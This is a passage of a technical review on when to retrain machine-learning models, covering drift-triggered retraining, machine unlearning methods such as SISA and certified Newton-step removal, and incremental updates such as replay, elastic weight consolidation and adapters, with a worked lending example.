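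To compare methods across datasets, Regol and colleagues added up the costs over a range of α, from zero to the value at which the oracle stops retraining. UPF had the lowest total on six of the seven datasets. On the seventh, the airplanes data, which record flight delays, CARA was ahead by 0.5%. UPF beat the next best method by 18% on a set of wildlife photographs, 8% on one synthetic dataset and 5% on the electricity data. On the other three, its lead was below 0.5%, a difference an operator would hardly notice.

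The tests of statistical significance are weaker than they look. The wildlife result comes from three trials. The other datasets had ten, but those trials reuse much of the same data. The set of restaurant and hotel reviews has 67,395 records, and each trial needs 15 blocks of 4,000, so any two trials share at least 88% of their records. Regol and colleagues also left out CARA's subtraction step, so they did not test quite the method that Mahadevan and Mathioudakis proposed.

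Mahadevan and Mathioudakis tested CARA themselves on three recorded datasets. On the electricity data, averaged over many retraining costs, CARA's threshold version cost 8% more than their oracle, compared with 17% more for never retraining and 286% more for ADWIN. But these costs come from the same staleness estimate that CARA is designed to minimise, not from actual mistakes. In their separate accuracy figures, ADWIN was right 72% of the time on the electricity data against 68% for CARA, and 80% against 66% on forest-cover records, where ADWIN retrained more than twice as often. They claim in their abstract that CARA is more accurate than the drift detectors on real data, but no version of CARA beat ADWIN's average accuracy on any of the three datasets.

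Dasari replayed streams of records under a different rule, which fixed the number of retrainings at 5, 10 or 20 and imposed a delay before each new model went into use. The table shows the accuracy of models that stayed frozen between retrainings, measured on synthetic data after the relation between features and labels changed.

| Policy | Sudden change | Gradual change | Change back and forth |
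|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Retrain when recent errors pass a threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| Retrain when ADWIN signals drift | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never retrain | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

The simple schedule did clearly better than the triggers for sudden and gradual change. The triggers' lead in the last column was too small to be statistically reliable. Dasari traced the triggers' failures to how they used the retraining allowance. The error threshold reacted to random noise, and with the shortest delay it used up every retraining before the change happened. ADWIN instead retrained too little, missing most gradual changes because slowly rising errors never produce a sharp contrast between old and new. Schedules also have a problem when the delay is longer than the interval between retrainings. With a delay of 520 steps and a retraining due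 every 500, the operator has to skip every second one.

Dasari's results are consistent with those of Mahadevan and Mathioudakis, whose fixed-interval version cost 64% more than the oracle on the electricity data. Dasari capped the number of retrainings but did not count their cost, so the results don't reflect what ADWIN saved by retraining less often. A schedule that always uses every allowed retraining does well on that measure, but it can be wasteful when each retraining adds to the cost. *Cost-sensitive retraining via posterior learning debt* (2026) makes this criticism of retraining by the calendar, which may come too early or too late.

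When Dasari let the model make a small update after every record, none of 54 comparisons showed a difference of practical importance, even between retraining and never retraining. On the loan data, the model that was never retrained was right 71.5% of the time, against 70.2% for the model retrained on a fixed schedule. The model was linear and received each correct answer immediately after its prediction, which no lender could arrange. For systems that do learn almost continuously, such as those that bid for advertising space, *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2026) argues that the useful question is how much to learn from each observation. It acknowledges that rules of this kind help less when an organisation cannot estimate what its model's mistakes cost.

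### What replaying recorded data cannot show

A replay uses outcomes recorded while another model, or a person, was making the decisions. A lender has no outcomes for the people it refused, so a replay cannot measure how often a retrained model would be wrong about them. A replay also cannot show how people would react to a new model. If fraudsters change tactics after a card company installs one, the model will go out of date faster than any replay predicts, which is a serious gap for a method developed at a payments company.

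These tests also make new models available too soon, which favours retraining. Regol and colleagues let the operator retrain on a period's data and use the new model in that same period. Dasari included the delay of training and installation but not the wait for labels. In the six-month example, if each new model were already two months old when it went into use, its error rate would start at 0.28 instead of 0.20. At α = 0.10, the best choice would then be a single retraining in month 4, with a total of 1.90, compared with 1.92 for two retrainings.

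## What theory guarantees when data are removed without retraining

A lender has some choice about when to retrain in response to drift, but much less when it receives a deletion request, even if the request arrives the day after a retraining. A lender that already retrains every month can leave the record out of the next run at no extra cost and still meet the one-month deadline in CNIL's guidance, so machine unlearning matters mainly to organisations that retrain less often.

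*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) sets a strict standard. Unlearning is exact if it produces each possible model with the same probability as training without the removed record would. The standard compares probabilities because training a neural network involves random choices, such as the starting parameters and the order of the records, so two runs on the same data end with different parameters.

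### Splitting the data in advance

Their own method, SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), meets this standard by limiting how far a record's influence can spread.

1. The operator splits the training data at random into S parts, called shards.
2. A separate model trains on each shard, and the models exchange nothing.
3. For each new case, all S models vote and the majority decides.
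4. When someone asks for a deletion, the operator retrains only the model whose shard held the record.

With N records split into S shards, one deletion means retraining on about N/S records, which is S times less work than retraining on all of them. If the operator handles K requests one at a time, the expected total is K(N/S − 1) − K(K − 1)/(2S) records, or roughly K × N/S. The small second term accounts for the shards shrinking as they lose records.

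Handling the requests together is cheaper, but the advantage over a single full retraining then fades quickly. A given shard escapes one request with probability 1 − 1/S and all K requests with probability (1 − 1/S)^K. The expected number of records to retrain on is therefore

N × (1 − (1 − 1/S)^K) − K

For large S the bracket is close to 1 − e^(−K/S). (Bourtoule and colleagues give a similar approximation but leave out the minus sign in the exponent.) The table shows the share of the data that the operator must retrain on.

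| Requests handled together | 5 shards | 20 shards | 100 shards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| 5 | 67% | 23% | 5% |
| 20 | 99% | 64% | 18% |
| 60 | 100% | 95% | 45% |

Once requests outnumber shards three to one, the saving almost disappears. Bourtoule and colleagues cite evidence of about one request per million records in practice, which would keep most operators near the top of the table.

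Slicing reduces retraining a little further. Each shard's model trains on the first slice of its data, then on the first two slices, and so on, and the operator saves the parameters before adding each slice. If the deleted record was in slice 30, training restarts from the copy saved just before that slice was added. Later rounds use the most data, so a restart from a random slice still repeats about two-thirds of the work. Slicing therefore speeds up a single deletion by at most 1.5 times on average. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, the operator must also store 1,000 copies of the parameters, which take up about 80 gigabytes for a network with 20 million parameters.

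Bourtoule and colleagues tested that configuration. SISA was 4.63 times faster than full retraining for 8 deletions from a set of shopping records, and 2.45 times faster for 18 deletions from photographs of house numbers. It lost less than two percentage points of accuracy on both. SISA did much worse on ImageNet, which has 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. For 39 deletions it was only 1.36 times faster, and the share of photographs whose true class was among the model's five best guesses fell by 19.45 points. Twenty shards leave each model about 64 photographs per class, which is too few for a task this hard. Even on the simple tasks, using more than 20 shards lowered accuracy by more than five points.

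Starting each model from a network already trained on public data recovered most of the lost accuracy. With ten shards and a 100-class dataset, the remaining gap in top-five accuracy was under one percentage point. This works as long as nobody can demand deletions from the public data.

The accuracy lost to sharding costs the operator money every month, whether or not anyone asks for a deletion. At $1,000 a month per point, a two-point loss costs our lender $2,000 a month. With 20 shards and one deletion a month, sharding saves $3,800 of the $4,000 computing cost in the earlier ledger, which more than covers that loss. If twenty deletions are handled together, it saves only about $1,400, which is less than the loss. Every prediction also requires running 20 models instead of one, which could matter more than retraining for a model with heavy traffic.

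*Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) shows that SISA's exactness guarantee holds when deletion requests do not depend on the models the operator has published. If people request deletion because of what a published model predicts about them, their requests depend on how the data were randomly split, and the remaining split no longer follows the distribution that a fresh start would give. To fix this, the paper draws each shard independently of the others. A record may then be in several shards, all of which need retraining when it is deleted.

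Deletion requests can also cluster. Deleting a whole class of records affects every shard when the data were split at random. *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026) develops variants of the method for this case. Bourtoule and colleagues suggest putting the data of people who are likely to request deletion into the same small shards, but warn that this could make predictions less fair.

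### Undoing a record with one step

SISA has to be in place before training starts. Many companies build on a large model that someone else has already trained. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *Towards Lifecycle Unlearning Commitment Management* that these companies can often use exact methods only for their own later training. Approximate methods instead edit the model's parameters after training.

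The most important of these is a Newton step, and it follows from how training ends. Write w* for the trained parameters. If training has reached the lowest loss, the gradients of all the records add up to zero there, so the gradient of the retained set is exactly opposite to that of the forget set:

g_retained(w*) = −g_forget(w*)

After the deletion, the operator wants the parameters w at which the retained gradient alone is zero. Near w*, that gradient changes roughly in a straight line, at a rate given by the Hessian H of the retained set's loss (the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the loss curves):

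g_retained(w) ≈ −g_forget(w*) + H(w − w*)

Setting this to zero and solving for w gives

w = w* + H⁻¹ g_forget(w*)

Training moved the parameters against the forgotten records' gradient, and the step removes that contribution. The inverse Hessian sets the step's size and direction. The correction is larger for parameters that the retained data constrain only weakly, because the forgotten records had more effect on them. Statisticians use nearly the same formula, called the influence function, to estimate how much one record affects a model. That version often uses the Hessian of all the data, which the operator can compute once in advance.

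### Four records and a straight line

Take four records (x, y): (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 7). The least-squares line through all four is y = −0.8 + 2.2x. The owner of (3, 7) now asks for deletion. The other three lie exactly on y = x, so full retraining would give an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. The Newton step gets there without refitting:

1. The old line predicts 5.8 at x = 3, which is 1.2 too low. With a loss of half the squared error, the record's gradient is −1.2 × (1, 3) = (−1.2, −3.6), for the intercept and the slope.
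2. The Hessian adds up the matrix with rows (1, x) and (x, x²) over the three retained records. Its rows are (3, 3) and (3, 5), and those of its inverse are (5/6, −1/2) and (−1/2, 1/2).
3. The inverse times the gradient is (0.8, −1.2).
4. The new intercept is −0.8 + 0.8 = 0 and the new slope is 2.2 − 1.2 = 1.

The result is exact because the gradient of a squared error is linear in the parameters, so the approximation in the derivation becomes an equality. The same holds for any number of records and parameters, as long as the retained data determine the parameters.

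With the Hessian of all four records, the step would give y = −0.56 + 1.84x, only 30% of the way to the right answer, because one record out of four has a lot of influence. Among a million similar records, the difference would be very small.

Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, also point out that the step is exact for least squares. However, their formula for the Hessian of the squared error omits a factor of 2. Combining this Hessian with the correct gradient would double the length of the step and give a slope of −0.2 in the example.

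### Least squares with only part of the data

The Hessian in the example needs all the retained records, which an operator may no longer have or may not want to read again. Xie, Zhang and Li (2026), in *Efficient machine unlearning with minimax optimality*, estimate it from a random sample of them. With p parameters, N retained records and a sample of n, their error is at most a constant times

√(p/N) + f × d × √(p/n)

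Here f is the forget set's share of the original data, and d is the distance between the parameters that fit the forget set and those that fit the retained set. Full retraining also has the first term, because any model trained on limited data has some error. The second term is the extra error from not retraining. Xie and colleagues prove that no method with the same information (the old model, the forget set and the sample) can improve on this worst-case error by more than a constant factor, which makes the method minimax optimal up to that constant.

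One of the simulations has 50 parameters, 20,000 retained records, 1,000 forgotten records, a distance of 2 and a 10% sample. Ignoring the constant, the first term is 0.05 and the second is 0.015. Keeping the old model would add about 0.095 instead of 0.015, and fitting a new model to the sample alone would give an error of 0.16.

In a test on Yelp reviews, with 129,144 retained and 38,569 unusually short or long ones to remove, the method predicted ratings about as well as full retraining. It took 0.25 seconds, compared with 0.44 for retraining. That difference matters little in practice. The more useful gain is that the operator needs only a 10% sample of the retained data, and only the features in that sample, not the outcomes.

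### Hiding what the step leaves behind

For other losses the gradient is not linear in the weights, so the Newton step leaves a small error. Guo and colleagues explain why even a small error can be a problem. Suppose only one borrower in the lender's data had a certain occupation code. Retraining without that borrower, with the usual penalty on large weights, would give the code a weight of exactly zero. If the weight is 0.003 after the deletion, anyone who sees the parameters can tell that such a borrower was once in the data.

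Their answer is certified removal, which limits how well anyone could tell the edited model from a retrained one. For every set T of possible models,

e^(−ε) ≤ P(edited model is in T) / P(retrained model is in T) ≤ e^ε

The parameter ε limits how well anyone can tell a model updated to remove data from one retrained without that data. When ε = 1, someone who starts with even odds and then sees the model can be at most 73% sure which of the two it is. When ε = 0, the removal is exact. A looser version allows the limit to fail with a small probability, δ.

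The operator adds a random term to the loss during the original training, which blurs the parameters enough to hide the error left by removals. Each removal uses up part of a fixed error allowance, and the operator retrains from scratch when the allowance runs out. Guo and colleagues needed 0.48 seconds per removal, compared with 124 seconds for retraining, on a task of recognising scenes in a million photographs. The model could handle more than 10,000 removals, but its accuracy fell from 88.6% to 83.3%. Unusual records, such as oddly shaped handwritten digits, used up more of the allowance than typical ones.

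The more tightly the operator can bound the error, the less noise it needs to add. For logistic regression, if no record's feature vector is longer than 1, the worst-case bound on the gradient left after the removal update is 1/(λ²(n − 1)), where n is the number of records and λ is the strength of the penalty on large weights. With a million records, the bound is 0.01 at λ = 0.01 but 100 at λ = 0.0001, which is too large to be useful. A bound computed from the actual data was several orders of magnitude smaller but still far above the true error. Some of the lost accuracy therefore comes from adding more noise than the true error requires.

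When the number of features p grows along with the number of records, a second Newton step makes the error shrink much faster. In *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025), the error shrinks in proportion to p^(−0.5) after one step and p^(−1.5) after two. Going from 100 to 10,000 features would make the error 10 times smaller with one step and 1,000 times smaller with two.

### Replaying the training

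DeltaGrad approximates each step of retraining, not just the final parameters. At every step, it computes the gradient of the forgotten records exactly, which takes little computation when there are few of them, and subtracts it from an estimate of the gradient over all the data. To get that estimate, it takes the gradient saved at the same step of the original training and uses an approximate Hessian, built from earlier steps, to correct for the difference between the original and new parameters. DeltaGrad computes the full gradient only in the first steps and then at regular intervals. If it does so every fifth step, it can be nearly five times faster than retraining.

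Wu and colleagues prove a guarantee for DeltaGrad when the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere. When r of n records are removed, the unchanged model typically differs from a retrained one by an amount proportional to r/n, and DeltaGrad's error shrinks faster than r/n. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights meets the convexity condition, but neural networks don't.

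DeltaGrad adds no noise, so it gives no certificate, and the occupation code could still be detectable in the updated model. Its saved gradients also pose a privacy risk, because they include the deleted record's contribution until the operator replaces them.

### Why deep networks are harder

The derivation of the Newton step assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training has reached it. The loss of a deep network has many low points, and training usually stops before the gradient reaches zero. Retraining from new random parameters may end at a different set of parameters, so no single set is correct.

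Where the loss is almost flat, the inverse of the Hessian is huge, so a tiny gradient produces an enormous Newton step. Where the loss curves downwards, the step moves towards a maximum. The Hessian is also very large. For a network with 20 million parameters, it has 400 trillion entries and would fill about 1.6 petabytes. Guo and colleagues therefore support deletion only from a final linear layer, on top of a network trained either on public data or with enough noise to protect every record.

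Later methods add a constant to the diagonal of the Hessian (damping) so that the loss appears to curve upwards. *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift* (Guo and Cao, 2026) shows that these methods are still inaccurate when the deletions are not a random sample. For example, people in one country may use a new privacy right all at once, or a lender may drop its oldest loans, which differ from the rest. Such deletions move the retrained model's parameters further from the old ones, where a linear approximation made at the old parameters is less accurate.

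The certificate suffers even more. To hide a distance of at most D between the edited and the retrained model, the operator adds noise to every parameter with a standard deviation of at least

D × √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

With ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001, that is 4.3 times D, so a loose estimate of D can ruin the model. Guo and Cao get a tighter limit by taking several small Newton steps, each restricted to a region where the approximation is reliable. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, their edited network's F1 score was 3.2 points below that of a retrained network, compared with 9.3 points below for a single damped step. Part of the difference arises because the retrained networks used for comparison were not equally good, but Guo and Cao's edited network also scored higher than the single-step one, at 73.6 against 69.2.

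The networks had three layers. The proof also assumes that the damped loss curves upwards throughout the area the method searches, and it measures the distance to the lowest point in that area. A network retrained from new random parameters need not end up there, so the certificate does not guarantee that the updated network is close to a retrained one.

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Machine Unlearning via Influence Approximation*, avoid using the Hessian by treating deletion as a form of incremental update. By the influence formula, adding a record shifts the parameters by about −(1/n)H⁻¹ times the gradient of its loss, and deleting it shifts them by about the same amount in the opposite direction. Deleting a record therefore has about the same effect as adding one with the opposite gradient. The method doesn't need to construct that record, because an ordinary gradient step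 on it is the same as a gradient ascent step on the deleted record's loss.

In the four-record example, the correct line after removing (3, 7) has slope 1 and intercept 0. The opposite of (3, 7) is (3, 4.6), as far below the old line as the original was above it. Adding it and refitting only moves the slope from 2.2 to 1.99. An uphill step without the Hessian can bring the slope to exactly 1, but it moves the intercept from −0.8 to −1.2, further from 0.

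Liu and colleagues try to prevent such damage by adding a gradient descent step on the retained data. At an exact minimum of the training loss, the gradients on the retained and forgotten data are equal and opposite, so the added step only doubles the update. It can help when a network's training stopped early. Their full method also changes the original training to keep every record's gradient small, so it cannot be applied to a model trained in the ordinary way.

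In each test, a random 5% of the training data was deleted. The last two columns compare the resulting model with a retrained one, first on accuracy and then on the success of a membership inference attack, which uses a model's answers to guess whether a record was in its training data.

| Network and data | Retraining | Unlearning | Accuracy gap (points) | Attack gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
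| Small network, shopping records | 138 s | 2 s | 0.2 | 8.2 |
| ResNet18, house numbers | 575 s | 12 s | 0.7 | 3.1 |
| ResNet18, photographs in 10 classes | 424 s | 19 s | 0.4 | 20.1 |
| VGG19, photographs in 100 classes | 747 s | 16 s | 2.9 | 23.6 |

The method is 22 to 69 times faster than retraining. The accuracy gaps are mostly small, but the attack gaps in the last two rows are not, so the edited network still responds to the deleted photographs differently than a retrained network would. A rival method that approximates the Hessian took 3,078 seconds on the third task, about seven times as long as retraining.

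### Whether anyone can check

An outsider cannot confirm a deletion by inspecting the parameters. In the example, suppose the owner of (1, 1) also asks for deletion after (3, 7) has been removed. The two remaining records still give y = x, so retraining would not change the model, and an operator that ignored the request would have the same model as one that complied. Bourtoule and colleagues acknowledge that models trained on different data can have the same parameters, and their definition assumes an honest operator.

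Training logs are not conclusive evidence of removal either. Wang and colleagues cite work by Thudi and colleagues showing that an operator can fake the verification of approximate unlearning without changing the model. Newer protocols let an operator prove that it ran a given unlearning procedure. But Wang and colleagues point out that, with an approximate method, running the procedure faithfully does not guarantee that the record's influence is gone.

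The remaining option is to test the model's behaviour. Dine, Furon and Faure (2025), in *Improving Unlearning with Model Updates Probably Aligned with Gradients*, note that in practice the retrained model isn't available, so nobody can measure how close the edited model is to it. Membership inference attacks are the usual substitute, but they make mistakes. A model may predict an easy record confidently without having been trained on it, and an attack that uses little computation will then wrongly indicate that the deletion failed. More reliable attacks train new models for each record they test, which can take more computation than the retraining the operator wanted to avoid.

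Wang and colleagues built a test that takes less computation, needs only one extra model, and scores how completely each record has been removed. When they applied it to recent approximate methods, they found that traces of deleted records remained and that the model handled retained records worse.

The objection is therefore strong against approximate unlearning in deep networks, but weaker against least squares and SISA, where the effect of a correctly executed deletion is mathematically proven. An auditor with access to the data could repeat the least-squares calculation, or retrain one shard if the operator had recorded the random choices made in training. The operator might still not have done what it claims, but the same doubt applies to full retraining.

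### Deletion and prediction are different aims

How much this matters depends on why the data must be removed. If the lender finds errors in a batch of records, it wants the predictions a retrained model would make, and a slight remaining influence from the bad records does no harm. Xie and colleagues designed their method for this purpose and do not require the result to be independent of the forget set. For such a lender, the 0.4-point accuracy gap in the third row of the table is a good result, and the attack gap is irrelevant.

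If a borrower asks for erasure, removing the data matters more than accuracy, because the lender has to remove it but the law does not require the new model to predict as well as a retrained one would. SISA on ImageNet deletes the data but loses 19 points on its accuracy measure, while the photograph classifier in the third row keeps its accuracy but may still reveal who was in the data. Comparisons that report only running time and accuracy are therefore weak evidence of whether a method can replace retraining for erasure requests.

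Researchers also disagree about how much influence may remain. Bourtoule and colleagues allow none. Guo and colleagues accept a limited amount, and by their definition a model trained with enough noise needs no change when someone asks for deletion. Article 17 of the GDPR sets no value of ε that would count as erasure. CNIL's exception for disproportionate burdens makes certified removal easiest to defend for models that are very expensive to retrain, but these are mostly deep networks, for which the certificates are weakest.

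## What experiments show about adding new data to a trained model

Deletion requests are rare, but a lender gets new loans every month. The update that takes the least computation is to continue training the old model on the new loans alone. The four records from the deletion example show the risk of doing this when one record is added instead of deleted. The old model is the line y = x, which fits (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2) exactly, and the new record is (3, 7). The table compares full retraining on all four records with some updates that take less computation, using the sum of squared errors.

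| Update | New line | Error on the three old records | Error on the new record | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | y = x | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| Train on the new record alone | y = 0.4 + 2.2x | 10.56 | 0 | 10.56 |
| The same, with a penalty for changing important parameters | y = 0.43 + 1.77x | 5.43 | 1.63 | 7.06 |
| Train on the new record and two stored old ones | y = −0.5 + 2x | 2.75 | 2.25 | 5.00 |
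| Full retraining | y = −0.8 + 2.2x | 3.36 | 1.44 | 4.80 |

Training only on the new record makes the model fit that record perfectly but no longer fit the others well, which is catastrophic forgetting on a very small scale.

### Warm start

Researchers call training that begins from the old parameters a warm start. It should need fewer epochs, because the model already does well on most of the data. An operator that trains only on new data also needs to store only the old parameters.

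Continuing to train a model on the old and new data together prevents the forgetting, but it can leave the model less accurate than one trained from scratch. Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, compared warm-started and fresh image classifiers on CIFAR-10. Both kinds did equally well on the training images, but the warm-started ones did worse on new images. Both had been trained on the same data, so the starting point must have caused the difference. A network that has already fitted one dataset often learns less well from later data, which researchers call a loss of plasticity.

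Ash and Adams proposed a remedy, shrink-and-perturb, which multiplies the old parameters by a number such as 0.4 and adds a little random noise, so the network keeps part of what it learned but can still change. *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* (2026) uses the same method to grow small language models into larger ones, and the best multipliers were also between 0.2 and 0.4.

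How well a remedy works depends on the network. *Recovering Plasticity of Neural Networks via Soft Weight Rescaling* (2025) trained networks on half of a dataset for 100 epochs and then on all of it for 100 more. Ordinary penalties on large weights removed the warm-start disadvantage in most of the small networks but did not help VGG-16, a larger network. Shrink-and-perturb worked well on VGG-16 but barely helped the small networks.

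In most research on plasticity, a network's ability to keep learning from new data, the task changes abruptly. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) finds that loss of plasticity matters less when the data change gradually, as data on a lender's borrowers usually do.

### Replay

With replay, the operator keeps a sample of the old data and mixes it into the new data during training. In the table, the stored records are (0, 0) and (2, 2), each weighted by 1.5 so that together they count as three records. The total error is only 4% higher than with full retraining.

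Replay, which trains on new data plus a stored sample of the old, saves computing in proportion to the old data it leaves out. Storage usually costs much less than training. Verwimp, Hacohen and Tuytelaars (2025), in *Same accuracy, twice as fast*, estimate that the hard disks for ImageNet-21k, a very large photograph collection, cost about a fiftieth as much as training one large model on it. But the stored sample may contain personal data, in which case deletion requests apply to it too.

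Replay fails when the sample of old data leaves out something important, or when old data take up so much of the training that the model learns little from the new. The second problem may be the more common one now. *Forget Forgetting* (Cho, Moon and colleagues, 2025) studied the case where an operator can store plenty of old data but cannot afford full retraining. Models in this setting forgot little but struggled to learn new tasks. Simple replay beat more elaborate methods with a fraction of the computation, for both image classifiers and language models learning to follow instructions.

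### Elastic weight consolidation

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) needs no old data during the update. After training the old model, the operator estimates how much each parameter matters to the old data and stores that estimate with the old parameters. The update then minimises

loss on the new data + (λ/2) × Σᵢ Fᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

where wᵢ* is the old value of parameter i, and λ sets how much the old data count. Fᵢ, the parameter's Fisher information, is the average squared derivative of the log-probability of an outcome with respect to that parameter. The average runs over the old records, with outcomes drawn from the old model's own predictions. Where Fᵢ is large, a small change in the parameter would change the old predictions a lot, so the penalty holds it in place.

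For a least-squares line, Fᵢ is the average squared feature, which in the example is 1 for the intercept and 5/3 for the slope. With λ = 3, the number of old records, EWC gives the third row of the table. That is much better than training on the new record alone, but the total error is still 47% above that of full retraining because EWC penalises changes to each parameter separately. Full retraining raises the slope and lowers the intercept together, which increases the error on the old records much less than raising the slope alone, and EWC's penalty doesn't account for this. Using the full Hessian instead of separate values of Fᵢ would make the update match full retraining exactly in this example. For a large network, the Hessian is too big to store, which is also the problem with the Newton step.

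Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) stores two numbers per parameter, which takes about 160 megabytes for a network with 20 million parameters. *Continual Learning Strategies for 3D Engineering Regression Problems* (2025) notes that estimating Fᵢ, the importance of each parameter to the earlier data, takes extra computation.

### Adapters

A low-rank adapter, usually called LoRA, keeps the old parameters frozen and trains a small addition to them. A layer of a language model might have a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, which contains 16.8 million numbers. The adapter adds the product of two narrow matrices, 4,096 by r and r by 4,096, where r is the rank. At a rank of 128, the two matrices contain about 1 million numbers, 6% as many as the original matrix.

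An operator who updates a model by training an adapter can store each update as a small file and undo it by removing the adapter. Training an adapter also needs less GPU memory than training every parameter, but it isn't necessarily faster. Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, measured no speed-up, because each training step still runs through the whole frozen model.

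If an adapter's rank is too low, it cannot learn all the new information. Freezing the old weights doesn't prevent forgetting, because the model's predictions depend on both those weights and the adapter.

### Adding trees to a boosted ensemble

Many models for tabular data are boosted ensembles, which add up the predictions of hundreds of small decision trees. Each tree learns to correct the errors left by the earlier ones, so there is an obvious way to update the ensemble:

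1. Run the old ensemble on the new records and compute its errors.
2. Train a new tree to predict those errors.
3. Add a fraction of the tree's prediction, often a tenth, to the ensemble.
4. Repeat until the errors on held-out new records stop falling.

Adding new trees to an existing ensemble doesn't require the old data or recompute the old trees. If the old ensemble is wrong by the same amount everywhere, each new tree removes a tenth of the remaining error, so 22 trees remove about 90% of it. A lender that added 22 trees a month to an ensemble of 500 would have 764 after a year, and each prediction would take about 50% more computing.

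The new trees can also make existing predictions worse. If all the new loans are below $10,000, the new trees will apply the correction they learn for the largest of those loans to every larger loan too.

*Online Gradient Boosting Decision Tree* (2025) avoids the growth by changing the existing trees. When new records arrive, the method checks whether each split is still the best and keeps those that are. The same procedure can remove records.

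### Fresh and warm-started classifiers compared

Verwimp and colleagues measured how many training steps a warm-started classifier needs to match a fresh one. In their main test, the old model knew 70 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs. They then added the other 30 classes and kept all the old data. A plain warm start reached 65.3% accuracy, against 65.9% for a fresh network, and took about as long. They made four changes to it:

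- They applied shrink-and-perturb.
- They added a penalty that keeps parameters near the random values from which the first training started.
- They sampled the easiest 10% and the hardest 10% of the old photographs a tenth as often as the rest.
- They cut the training schedule to a quarter of its length.

With all four, the warm-started network reached 68.3% and matched the fresh network's accuracy in less than a fifth of the steps.

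Part of that gain does not come from the old model. When Verwimp and colleagues applied the changes to fresh networks, the penalty alone raised accuracy to 67.9%. On the quarter-length schedule, which gives both networks the same amount of computing, the fresh network reached 63.7% and the warm-started one 68.3%. On the full schedule, the warm-started network led by only 1.2 points, so the old model is most useful when computing is scarce.

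The next table gives their accuracy figures for other datasets. The modified warm start used a training schedule half the usual length. The fresh networks had none of the modifications, so the last two columns probably overstate the benefit of starting from the old model.

| Dataset (old + new classes) | Fresh network | Plain warm start | Modified warm start | Speed-up in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
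| CIFAR-10 (8 + 2) | 83.3% | 81.4% | 84.3% | 2.9 |
| ImageNet-100 (80 + 20) | 62.3% | 62.2% | 66.3% | 3.1 |
| ImageNet-200 (180 + 20) | 55.2% | 53.5% | 58.5% | 2.8 |
| Product photographs (100 + 23) | 74.6% | 74.9% | 76.8% | 2.2 |

The saving depends on how much of the data is new. On CIFAR-100, the half-length schedule gave a speed-up of 2.65 with 10 new classes and 2.30 with 70, compared with training a fresh network with the penalty. Computing was 40% of the lender's $10,000 cost, so a speed-up of 2.65 would save about $2,500.

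These experiments don't count the old model's training, which is reasonable for a model that is already deployed. However, they mostly add new classes, while a lender's classes stay the same and its applicants change. The test closest to drift started with a shopping site's own product photographs and added customers' photographs of the same products. In that test, a plain warm start was nearly as fast as the modified one but ended with lower accuracy.

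### Language models updated every month

Operators of large language models have the most to gain from updating, because computing dominates the cost. In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) ran the longest comparison, using 114 monthly collections of web pages from May 2013 to July 2024. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters on 110 billion tokens from the first month, then updated it once a month on an equal share of the remaining tokens. They compared this with training a new model from scratch about every two years, seven times in all.

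The table gives the average loss per token on web pages held out from training, relative to the model retrained in July 2024. A figure of 0.08 means the model gives the correct next token about 8% less probability than the retrained model does.

| Method | Total training tokens | Loss on earlier months | Loss on the current month |
|---|---|---|---|
| New data only | 440 billion | 0.082 | −0.011 |
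| EWC | 440 billion | 0.055 | 0.011 |
| Replay, every month so far in equal shares | 440 billion | 0.001 | 0.044 |
| Replay, half the tokens from the current month, smaller training steps over time | 440 billion | −0.002 | 0.016 |
| Retraining every two years | 1,160 billion | −0.003 | 0.037 |

On old pages, the fourth method did as well as retraining, and on current pages it did better, with 62% less computing. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) reduced forgetting by only a third and made the model worse on current pages. Giving each month an equal share of the training data worked badly for the current month, because by July 2024 only one token in 114 came from that month.

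The comparison favours updating in one respect, because by July 2024 the updated model had trained on 440 billion tokens and the newest retrained model on only 220 billion. When Li and colleagues limited the fourth method to 220 billion tokens, its losses were 0.025 and 0.055, both worse than those of the retrained models. The retrained July 2024 model averaged 50.6% on 22 standard tests, against 48.8% to 50.1% for the models updated with 440 billion tokens. An operator that wants a current model every month saves a great deal by updating, but one that can do without the intermediate versions would get a slightly better model from a single retraining, with half the tokens.

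The best amount of old data to replay depends on the subject. Replay improved the model on mathematics questions and on the documentation for NumPy, a programming library from 1995. It made the model worse on PyTorch, a library released in 2016, because many of the replayed pages were older than PyTorch.

*Beyond Static Models*, a 2026 survey, cites researchers who adapted a language model to new languages by training it on text in those languages mixed with some of the original training data. The adapted model outperformed models trained from scratch.

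### What a single update gains and loses

Öncel and colleagues updated six open models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on 6 billion tokens of educational text from web pages collected after the models' original training data ended. They then tested the models with questions drawn from daily news. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores on questions about events after the old cutoff rose by 0.043 on average, and those about earlier events by 0.027. Each model's average over 13 general tests stayed within 0.01 of its old value.

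Many answers changed in ways the averages don't show. The most improved model, with 7 billion parameters, went from wrong to right on 26.0% of true-or-false questions about earlier events and from right to wrong on 9.3%. Across 191 combinations of models, settings and question sets, models lost about six correct answers for every ten they gained. A company that had checked particular answers before the update would have to recheck them.

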